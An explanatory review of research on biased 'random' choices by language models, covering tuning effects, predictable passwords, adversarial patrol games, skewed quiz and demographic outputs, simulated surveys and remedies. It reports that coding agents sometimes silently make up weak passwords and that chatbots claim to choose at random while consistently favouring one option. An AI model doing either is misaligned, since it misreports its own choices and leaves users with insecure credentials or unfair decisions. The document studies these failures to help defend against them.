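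Harford also describes two older experiments on imagined randomness. In the late 1930s, Louis Goodfellow asked volunteers to write down imaginary coin tosses, and 78% began with heads. Alphonse Chapanis later had people fill a grid with thousands of random digits. The ten doubles, from 00 to 99, were the least common pairs of neighbouring digits. Language models show similar biases. GPT-4o answered heads in 85% of single tosses, and models that write long lists tend to avoid repeating the previous value.

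Leslie concludes that models choose 7 because they learn from human text, where 7 is a common "random" number. Gu and colleagues make a similar guess about 7 and 42. But GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of calls, far more often than people do. If human text were the whole explanation, base models, which are trained only to predict text, should be just as biased as chatbots.

### Base and tuned models compared

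*Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had found that base models choose random numbers more evenly than tuned ones. Those researchers had estimated this from samples, whereas Ansari calculated each number's probability from its tokens, including the final stop token. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a number with and without a space in front, so Ansari added the probabilities of the two spellings. Ansari then divided each result by the total for all valid numbers, so that the probabilities added up to 1. This method involves no random draws, so it has no sampling error and can show small differences that a hundred answers would miss.

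Base models do not reliably follow requests, so Ansari gave them two examples of a request with its answer, followed by a third request for them to complete. The tuned models received an ordinary chat request, with the word "Answer" already written at the start of their reply. Fifteen pairs of base and tuned models gave usable results, and tuning made the distribution less even in all 15. These are six of them, for numbers from 1 to 30:

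| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after tuning | Favourite before | Favourite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

With 30 numbers, the distance from an even distribution cannot exceed 0.967, so the tuned Gemma model was almost as uneven as possible. It gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, although its base model had given 17 slightly less than a 1 in 30 chance. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 model pairs and lowered it in the other five. Only three of the tuned models had the same favourite number as their base model.

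Gu and colleagues found a similar difference for single digits. With reasoning turned off, the base versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B chose each digit between 5% and 14% of the time. Their tuned versions each favoured one digit, choosing it 66% and 69% of the time, respectively.

Ansari also checked which human habits the models shared. There were 16 tests of base models and 33 of tuned ones, since most tuned models were tested with two prompt formats. Apart from the first row, the results below are for numbers from 1 to 100:

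| Habit | In Kubovy and Psotka's account? | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring 7 (from 1 to 10) | Yes | Favourite in 11 of 16 tests | Favourite in 28 of 33 tests |
| Avoiding the endpoints | Yes | 1 and 100 about 40% as likely as other numbers | Almost never chose either |
| Preferring odd numbers | Yes | Slightly (1.16 times as likely as even) | Usually (2.09 times as likely) |
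| Avoiding the midpoint | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Avoiding multiples of 10 | No | No (92% of their fair share) | Almost completely |

The comparison of odd and even numbers leaves out the endpoints, multiples of 5 and each model's most frequent answer, because a model that rarely picks round numbers would otherwise appear biased towards odd ones.

Human text is a plausible source of the preference for 7, because most base models already favoured that number before tuning. Base models were also about as uneven as people. Counting only their extra 7s, people's answers were 0.184 away from an even distribution. When models chose from 1 to 10, a nearly identical range, the median distance was 0.190 for base models and 0.736 for tuned ones.

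The avoidance of round numbers is harder to explain by human text, because it appeared only after tuning and people don't always avoid such numbers. In *Psychophysical study of numbers*, Baird and Noma (1975) asked people for numbers they thought others would produce, and multiples of 10 and 100 were especially common. But Baird and Noma did not ask for random numbers, and a person trying to seem random might well avoid 50.

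Ansari suggests that the tuning examples contain such human habits, but could not test this, and writes that no tuning data is public for any model in the study. However, Jang and colleagues describe OLMo-2's full training pipeline as public, so researchers could search its examples for requests to pick a number.

None of the models Ansari tested had more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the results come from one English prompt. Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

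### One training stage at a time

Jang and colleagues measured OLMo-2 after each stage of its training. They used five tasks with stated probabilities, such as a fair coin and a 70/30 choice, and averaged the total variation distance from the requested distribution:

| Training completed | What the stage does | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicts text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates example answers | 0.321 |
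| Direct preference optimisation | Makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems | 0.442 |

The distance grew at every stage. But each stage started from the result of the previous one, so the figures do not show how much bias each stage would cause on its own.

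To check whether any extra training would have this effect, Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of additional tokens that were not instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

Another is that base and tuned models usually receive different prompts. To remove this difference, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, then added a fraction of the difference back to the base:

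weights = base + fraction × (tuned − base)

A fraction of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the tuned model. A fraction of 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. The average distances were:

| Fraction of the tuning | OLMo-2, supervised stage | Qwen2.5, all tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

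This is strong evidence that the tuning itself causes much of the bias. The prompt format may add to it in some models. Using the usual chat format raised the tuned Qwen model's distance from 0.459 to 0.540 but made almost no difference for OLMo-2.

All three base models that the researchers compared with tuned versions also failed both tasks with five unequal options, with distances of at least 0.30. Tuning helped in at least one case, reducing the distance for Llama 3.1 8B on the 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

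### How preference training can sharpen a choice

Preference training gives the model a reward for each answer, usually from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible result. If an answer y had the original probability π₀(y) and receives the reward r(y), its new probability is

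π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model starts with a perfectly even choice among 100 numbers, and one of them earns a reward 0.1 higher than the others. With β = 0.02, its probability is multiplied by e^(0.1/0.02) = e⁵ ≈ 148 before everything is rescaled. The new probability is

148 / (148 + 99) ≈ 60%

Each of the other numbers falls from 1% to about 0.4%. The result depends heavily on β:

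| β | Probability of the slightly preferred number |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% |

The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents as a guarantee against collapse onto a few answers. But a model that gives one number a 99.6% probability is still useless for a fair draw. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only resists it. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to always give the highest-scoring answer, however small its advantage.

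A small advantage could come from the people who rate the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters prefer typical text, meaning text to which a base model gives a high probability. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from a collection of human ratings called HelpSteer. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The more typical response tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues modelled this as

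r(y) = quality + α log π₀(y)

and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives, for answers of equal quality,

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose a base model chooses 7 about as often as people do, with a probability of 28%, and gives each of nine other numbers 8%. The number 7 is then 3.5 times as likely as any other. Raising the probabilities to the power of 5 makes it 3.5⁵ ≈ 525 times as likely, and its probability rises to 525/(525 + 9) ≈ 98%. This would turn the human preference for 7 into one very similar to GPT-4o's.

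The same calculation could explain why tuned models avoid endpoints. If a number is 0.36 times as likely as its neighbours in the base model, it would be only 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.006 times as likely in the tuned model.

But typicality cannot explain all of Ansari's results. If it were the only cause, every tuned model would keep its base model's most common number, but 12 of the 15 did not. Multiples of 10 would also stay common, since base models chose them about as often as chance would. The HelpSteer ratings were for whole responses, so they do not show whether raters prefer one random number to another.

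### Bias without preference training

Preference training can't be the only cause, because models show the bias without it. Jang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B v0.3, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45. For Llama 3.1 8B, which did have preference training, the distance rose less, from 0.19 to 0.34. OLMo-2 also became more biased during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

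*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured a related loss of variety in Olmo 3, using how much 16 generated answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The prompts covered 15 kinds of task, including summaries, code and stories. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the variety in a version trained on the written reasoning of two other models, and 38% in a version trained on examples from a wider range of sources. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning lost 7% on average.

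This conflicts with an earlier study. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises that study as finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and direct preference optimisation reduces it. The results from Karouzos and colleagues could reconcile the two, because the loss at each stage depended on the training data as well as the method. Their comparison is imperfect, though, because the version with more varied examples started from the version that had already lost 62%.

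Some loss of variety is useful because it comes from a tuned model giving fewer wrong answers, which tend to differ from one another. On one set of short programming problems, only 38% of the loss came from less variety among correct programs. Losing variety has no such benefit when a model is asked for a random number, because every number in the range is equally correct.

Jang and colleagues suspect that the common cause is training that scores one answer at a time. If a question has a best answer, a model does well by giving it every time. Random draws should vary, but a single answer can't show whether they vary in the right proportions. Their measurements on GPT-4o fit this explanation. When the prompt offered A and B without any probabilities, the gap between their logits was 6.5. When the prompt specified A 70% of the time and B 30%, the gap grew to 14.75, as if the model had been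 asked which option was more likely.

### Different favourites and the order of options

None of these explanations predicts which number a particular model will favour. In Ansari's 33 tests of tuned models choosing numbers from 1 to 100, the favourite was 42 in 13 tests and 73 in six, with many different favourites in the rest. Favourite names in fiction vary too. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Gemma models overuse Elara, while some others overuse Elias. Accidents of training could determine the favourite, since under the reward formula a tiny difference in reward between two equally good answers can become a large difference in probability. No one has tested this directly on random numbers.

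The effect of order is also unexplained. Gu and colleagues changed a model's favourite direction by rearranging the list, and Zheng and colleagues found that most models preferred the option labelled C whatever it contained. The preference for C does not seem to be simply copied from human tests. Harford repeats the advice that a student guessing among four options should choose B, because test writers put the right answer there more often.

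Jang and colleagues tested how changes to survey questions affected the variety of GPT-4o's answers. Changing the spacing, punctuation and opening words raised the entropy of the answers by only 0.004 bits, while reordering the options, rephrasing the question and moving the description of the imaginary respondent raised it by 0.6 bits. The researchers could not say why the second set of changes affects a model that otherwise gives nearly the same answer every time.

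## What goes wrong when passwords and decisions depend on a language model's choice?

A language model's tendency to repeat certain answers can do a lot of harm when an opponent gains by guessing the answer or when the people affected have a claim to equal chances, though it does little when someone asks for a number out of curiosity. Researchers have tested several of the harmful cases, and security companies have found published software containing passwords that language models probably wrote.

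### Passwords

In February 2026, the security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 independent calls. According to Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, the model returned `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` 18 times and gave only 30 different passwords in all.

The password manager KeePass rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits, and another strength meter, zxcvbn, estimated that cracking it would take centuries. Such meters judge one password at a time by its length, its mix of characters, and its resemblance to common words and formats. They have no way of knowing how often its source repeats itself. An attacker who tried only Claude's favourite would have been right 36% of the time, so the min-entropy is

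H_min = −log₂(18/50) ≈ 1.5 bits

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, but the true value is very likely between 1 and 2.1 bits. Like the wallet keys generated from a 32-bit seed, the password looks strong but comes from a short list.

Irregular's estimates are higher because they measure entropy instead of min-entropy. The company counted how often each character appeared at each position in Claude's passwords. More than half began with G, so the first character had 2.08 bits of entropy, compared with 6.13 for an even choice among 70 characters. Adding up the 16 positions gave 27 bits, while a random password has 98. This method probably overstates the total because it treats the positions as independent, although one character often determines the next. Counting whole passwords gives 4 bits, which is too low because a sample of 50 can give at most log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits.

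For GPT-5.2, Irregular could use the model's own probabilities, because OpenAI's interface reveals the five most likely options for each token. The company took one 20-character password and calculated the entropy at each step, treating all the less likely characters as a sixth option. The first character had 2.19 bits. Most of the others had less than 1 bit, and one of them, a 2, had a probability of 99.7%. The total was about 20 bits instead of more than 120. This method accounts for links between characters, since each probability depends on the text so far. But Irregular analyzed only one password this way, and grouping the unlikely characters slightly underestimates the entropy.

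GPT-5.2 had no favourite as strong as Claude's, but it gave one 16-character password twice in 50 responses, which would practically never happen with random passwords. Gemini 3 Flash began 41 of its 50 passwords with K or k. None of Claude's passwords repeated a character, whereas about 84% of random 16-character passwords would. Irregular suggests that Claude avoids repeats because they look less random. Models also avoid repeats when they write long lists of numbers.

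These tests used a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the highest that Claude allows, the favourite came up twice in ten calls, but ten calls are too few to show whether the change helped. At 0, it came up all ten times.

Irregular estimates that an attacker could crack a 20-bit password within seconds. This assumes that the attacker has stolen a website's file of hashed passwords and can test guesses without limit. A website that locks an account after a few wrong attempts would stop a search through a million passwords, but not an attacker who tried Claude's most common password once on each of many accounts. That attacker would get into about a third of the accounts whose passwords came from the same request to the same model with the same settings.

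The attacker would have to guess those settings, though. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords in published code, repeated the experiment with 40 models and 200 passwords from each. Its Claude Opus passwords always began with a lower-case letter, while most of Irregular's began with a capital G. The most frequent passwords therefore probably change with the wording or the setup, and an attacker would need a separate list for each common case. GitGuardian also found that only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, and that 96% of those from Llama 3.3 70B contained the string `Gx#8dL`. The GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password in this test, but 6% of GPT-5.2's contained `vQ7!mZ`.

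In an earlier test, Alexey Antonov, who leads a data science team at Kaspersky, generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek (Kaspersky, 2025). He ran them through a program he had built to estimate how easily an attacker could crack each one. The program rated 88% of DeepSeek's passwords and 87% of Llama's as too weak to withstand a skilled attacker, but only 33% of ChatGPT's. Between 26% and 32% of each model's passwords lacked a digit or a special character, even though the models had listed both as features of a good password. Like the strength meters, the program assessed each password separately, so Kaspersky's figures may not reflect the main weakness that Irregular found.

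All three companies sell security products or services, so they gain when people worry about passwords. Irregular published its lists, so anyone can check the counts. Kaspersky recommends its own password manager in its announcement, which includes neither the passwords nor the threshold for calling one weak. The basic finding does not depend on trusting either company, since it matches what academic researchers have found when language models pick numbers.

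### Coding agents that choose passwords unasked

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, often need a password partway through a job, for example to set up a database. They can get a strong one by running a single command that calls a cryptographic generator, but Irregular found that several agents sometimes made up the password themselves. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a password, the agent's user may not know that a language model chose it.

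Small changes in wording affected whether an agent ran a command to generate a password or made one up. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran the command when asked "Please generate a password", but made up its own when asked "Please *suggest* a password". Google's Gemini-CLI did the same. In some agents, a request to set up a "secure" MariaDB database often led to a properly generated password, but a request to set up a MariaDB database and then configure its main user could lead to a made-up one. The developer hadn't mentioned passwords in either case and might never look at the file that contains them. Irregular gives examples but doesn't report how often agents make up passwords.

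One agent wrote a fallback key into a web service, which the program would use unless its owner supplied another. The random-looking part of the key was

`4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`

Digits and letters alternate throughout the key. A random key made from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f would alternate like this about once in 18 million times. The first ten digits also include each of 0 to 9 exactly once, and the letters run through a to f twice, in a different order each time. This is the same balancing that makes a model's batches of numbers too even. If every key from this agent followed these patterns, an attacker would have about 2⁴⁷ keys to try instead of 2⁹⁶, even without knowing which orders the model produces most often.

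Even a random password is risky to write into source code, because anyone who can read the code can use the password. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that passwords and similar credentials in the code made up 7% of the weaknesses in language models' Python programs and 28% of those in their Java programs.

GitGuardian tried to measure how many model-made passwords are in use. It used the passwords it had collected to build Markov chains, simple statistical models in which the probability of each character depends only on the one before. In a test on new model-made passwords, the chains matched 65% of them to the right company's model. GitGuardian then ran the chains on 34 million passwords that appeared between November 2025 and March 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

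The chains classified 28,000 passwords as model-made, or about 1 in 1,200, and GitGuardian concluded that the problem "is not widespread". That count is uncertain. If the method wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 ordinary passwords, 17,000 of the 28,000 would be false alarms. It could also have missed many, since GitGuardian set strict thresholds and excluded one company's models because their passwords looked too much like those that people choose. The best evidence that agents write such passwords into real projects is 41 code changes that listed Claude as a co-author, out of about 8,700 that contained a password the chains attributed to Anthropic's models.

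An attacker can use the same chains to generate likely passwords to try. John the Ripper, a common password-cracking program, already has a mode for this, and GitGuardian used it to generate passwords that resemble Claude Opus 4.6's.

### Contests with an opponent

In a contest, an opponent can learn a model's habits by watching it. Gu and colleagues tested this with a security patrol. There are four servers, A to D, and the model chooses one to inspect on each request. An attacker who has studied its past choices attacks one server and succeeds unless the model inspects that server. The attacker does best by choosing the server that the model inspects least often, so

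attacker's success = 1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

where each p is the probability that the model inspects that server. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4, and the attacker always succeeds at least 75% of the time. Only an even choice among the servers holds the attacker to exactly 75%.

The prompt told the model to select each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit it. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 independent calls to each of three models:

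| Who chooses the server | Attacker's success | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fair draw | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 1 in 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C in 70% of calls and B in 29.7%. It inspected A about twice and D about once in 1,024 calls.

No attacker took part, so the researchers calculated the success rates from the inspection counts. This slightly exaggerates the rates, because even a fair agent will inspect one server least often by chance. A fair agent would have scored about 77% on this measure, so the exaggeration is tiny compared with the results. A real attacker would not need 1,024 observations. Someone who watched Gemini 3.1 Pro make 20 inspections would have a 94% chance of seeing it inspect only servers B and C, which a fair agent would do about once in a million times.

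Showing the model its past inspections would probably even out how often it inspects each server, but it might then avoid repeating its latest choice, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with digits. If an agent never inspected the same server twice in a row, an attacker could easily beat it by always attacking the last server inspected.

Rock-paper-scissors also calls for an even choice, since an opponent can exploit any preference. In *The Illusion of Randomness* (2025), Guo, Lv and colleagues asked 20 models to work out the best strategy and then choose an action. Each model played 100 independent games at temperature 1. All 20 correctly concluded that they should play each action a third of the time.

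The total variation distance from that strategy ranged from 0.107 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.667 for Qwen2.5-Max. Qwen2.5-Max made the same choice in every game, which gives the largest possible distance. Over 100 games, a fair player's distance would typically be about 0.06 and would be at least as large as GPT-4 Turbo's about 7% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo's result is weak evidence of bias. Chance cannot plausibly explain the other 19 results. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, also found GPT-4o mini "not very stochastic" when it played the game.

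Guo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4 played rock in 67% of rock-paper-scissors games. An opponent who always played paper would win 67% of those games, compared with a third against a random player. Against Qwen2.5-Max, an opponent could win every game after seeing one game.

The experiment is also evidence against the explanation that models simply choose the word they have read most often. Paper is more common than rock in all seven text collections that the researchers checked, but 11 of the 20 models favoured rock, whatever order the prompt listed the actions in. Replacing the three names with meaningless strings of ten letters did not remove the bias, and different models then favoured different positions in the list. Unusually, GPT-4.5 tended to choose the action that beats the first one named. When the prompt listed rock first, it played paper about 70% of the time,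 so an opponent who knew the prompt could win those games by playing scissors.

In both experiments, the models had been told or had worked out that they should choose evenly. A model could also fail earlier, by not realising that randomness would help. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, argues that earlier work often confused deciding to randomise with producing random choices. Yang tested only the decision, using a horse-race game in which the system supplied random choices and five models decided when to use them. A patrol agent needs both abilities, since its instructions may not mention that an attacker is watching.

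### Quiz answers and demographic targets

A multiple-choice test should spread its correct answers evenly over the positions, or students can score points by guessing the most common one. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical questions each, one per call, and told them to place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. All six failed to do this. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 54.6% of its correct answers at C and only 4.5% at A. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models strongly favoured C.

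A student who knew nothing could therefore score about 55% instead of 25% on GPT-OSS-120B's test by answering C to every question. A student who knew 40% of the answers on GPT-4o's test and chose B for the rest would score about 68%, compared with 55% on a fair test.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the models to describe people for an image generator. Each of 1,000 calls requested one person in a coat, and the prompt gave target shares for gender and ethnicity based on US census figures. These are the results, in per cent:

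| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 29.3 | 31.7 | 2.8 | 21.3 |
| White | 57.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 70.5 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| Hispanic | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| Black | 12.6 | 24.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 15.6 |
| Asian | 6.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
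| Other | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models erred in different directions. GPT-4o produced too many men, while Llama 4 Scout produced almost none. For ethnicity, Qwen3 32B came fairly close to the census, with a total variation distance of 0.07, but GPT-4o's distance was 0.39, and it described no Hispanic people in 1,000 calls. Someone who built an image collection from these descriptions might assume it matched the census because the prompt had asked for that.

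The models also left out unusual people. The target heights had a standard deviation of 10 cm around an average of 169 cm, so about one person in six should have been shorter than 159 cm. The heights the models generated had standard deviations of 0.9 to 5.6 cm. Seven coat colours were supposed to be equally common, but 96% of Llama 3.3's coats were green.

### False claims of random choice

Chatbots sometimes write that they chose at random, which could persuade someone that a decision was fair. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested such claims in ten models whose weights are public. Their questions forced a choice between two groups or two statements, with no information that could justify either. A simple example is whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths.

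The researchers asked each question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and picked out the pairs in which both answers contained a phrase about choosing randomly. A model that really chose at random would pick the same person both times in half of the pairs. One that always picked the woman would do so in 100%, and one that always picked the first option would do so in 0%. In a second experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to answer at random. These are some of the results for choices between men and women in situations where the chosen person benefits:

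| Model | Picked the same person both times while claiming a random choice | Picked the woman when told to answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35% | 55% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

If a model's preference is equally strong in every situation, picking the same person 90% of the time corresponds to a split of about 95/5. Figures well below 50%, like those of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, mean that an option's position often decided the result.

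Telling the models to answer randomly helped some of them. Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, but Qwen3.6 35B came close to an even split on four of the five sets of questions. An even split overall does not prove that the individual choices were random, because a model could always pick the woman in half of the situations and always the man in the other half. Qwen3.6 seems to have done something like this under the ordinary prompt, where it picked women only about 3 percentage points more often than men overall. When it described its choice as random, it still usually picked the same person in a given situation, so a rejected applicant might never have had a chance.

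Marcuzzi and colleagues identified the claims by searching for keywords, which can misclassify an answer, and they did not test any models with private weights.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of people in surveys. They give the model a description of a person, ask it a survey question, and treat the answer as one response from the part of the population that fits the description. This works only if the model's answers vary the way real people's answers do.

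Jang and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o and questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They described each imaginary respondent by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. They tested 100 combinations of a respondent and a question, asking GPT-4o 50 times for each. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80% one answer came up more than 90% of the time.

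Six characteristics describe a large group of people who disagree with one another, so the model's answers should vary, even though one real person might well give the same answer every time. Suppose a survey covers two equally large groups, and 55% of one and 45% of the other support a policy. If the model always gives each group's majority answer, the survey will show support of 100% and 0%. The overall figure of 50% happens to be right, but the gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to 100. If support were 60% in one group and 55% in the other, the survey would show that everybody supported the policy.

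In the main test, GPT-4o simulated 100 respondents answering 100 questions, and its answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. Having the model imitate the people who had actually answered each question did not help, as the distance was 0.48. The distance fell to 0.22 when the researchers asked the model to estimate the percentages directly, so ignorance of public opinion explains only part of the error. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, they were more accurate than the simulated respondents.

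### When variety is enough

Many tasks need varied answers but don't need each answer to have a particular probability. Gu and colleagues give the example of evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, and the system tests each version and keeps the best. Researchers have used this method to discover new algorithms. If the model favours some kinds of change, the search may waste time on them, but the system still keeps a good version because it scores well in the tests. Bias does even less harm when someone wants ideas for a story or a place to have lunch, because they can ask again if the answer is dull.

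This is a good reason not to treat every biased answer as a failure. But a strong enough bias also removes variety, which can cause problems even without an attacker. A company that had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose one of the four servers for a routine check each day would wait almost three years, on average, for it to choose server D. A programmer who tests software with "random" numbers from a model that always answers 47 is testing only one case.

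### Experiments and actual harm

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. Researchers wrote the prompts for the patrol, the quizzes and the hiring decisions, so no real server, student or applicant was affected. The results don't show how often employers, schools or lottery organisers leave such choices to a chatbot.

The passwords on GitHub are real, but neither Irregular nor GitGuardian reports a break-in that relied on guessing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents and risks. Its summaries of the two rounds of warnings, *AI-Generated Passwords Pose Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) and *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), describe a danger to users but identify no victims. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google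 did not respond to questions about Irregular's findings before publication.

Biased allocation could distort the results of a medical trial, because a doctor who can predict the next treatment can choose which patient gets it. Chatbots do not appear to have allocated participants in any published trial. Even a 2025 trial of language models, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, used an ordinary random number generator. It also varied the size of the blocks used to balance the two groups and hid each allocation in a sealed envelope, so nobody could predict the next one.

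The lack of recorded victims is only weak evidence that there are none. A thief who guesses a password logs in just like one who stole it, so the victim may never learn that the password was easy to guess because a model often produces it. Someone who loses an unfair draw sees only one result and cannot distinguish bias from bad luck.

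## Which ways of getting a fair random choice from a language model work?

Draws from a language model generally get fairer as more of the randomness comes from outside the model. Some remedies rely on the probabilities that the model gives each answer. Others make the model write a random string and calculate a choice from it, and the rest use random numbers from outside. A single answer can't show whether a draw was fair, so judging a remedy requires many repeated calls and knowing where its randomness comes from.

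### Better prompts

Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, with the same five tasks each time: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven choices from 1 to 5. Eight prompts asked for one value per call, with 200 calls per task. The last two in this table asked for the whole distribution at once:

| Prompt | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
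| Report of the model's measured errors | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| Errors and target described in the third person | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about the bias | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Four steps of silent reasoning | 0.43 |
| A written sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| List of 20 values | 0.03 |
| The probabilities, with a program making the draws | 0.03 |

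In the written procedure, the model names a random number u between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 choice, answers A if u is below 0.7. This would work if the model chose u uniformly, but on this task GPT-4o named only values from 0.23 to 0.65, which all lead to A. The distance from the 70/30 target was 0.30, the same as for a plain request.

Changing the prompt's wording can help, but not reliably. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, and tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 70B had an average error of 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1. The error fell to 0.12 with the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both a 0 and a 1, but other models did best with other wordings. Asking for longer reasoning did not consistently help either.

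### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

The last prompt in the table worked because GPT-4o only wrote down the probabilities, and NumPy made 200 draws from them. The remaining distance is about what chance would produce, since the share of heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin is typically off by 0.03. The task was easy, though, because the model could copy the probabilities from the prompt. A programmer who knows the probabilities can give them directly to a random number generator.

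The list of 20 values had the right totals, but GPT-4o wrote nearly the same list every time. Someone who needs one value from such a list should have a program pick the position at random.

Asking a model to describe the probabilities is more useful when it has to work them out itself, as with public opinion. A program can ask for the percentages once, then draw each simulated respondent's answer from them. The draws will be fair, but they will reproduce any mistake in the percentages. On the Pew survey questions, GPT-4o's estimates were still 0.22 away from the real results.

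Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, applies the same idea to open-ended requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, such as 0.35 for one joke and 0.25 for another. A program then draws a joke from the list. When Jang and colleagues tried verbalized sampling on the survey questions, its distance was 0.23, which was not significantly different from the 0.22 for their own version.

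Jokes have no correct probabilities, so verbalized sampling can only add variety, and it may add no more than a simpler request would. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with verbalized sampling.

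### Seed strings written by the model

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, proposed a prompt that has the model make its own seed. The model

1. writes a random string;
2. turns the string into a number;
3. uses the number to choose an option.

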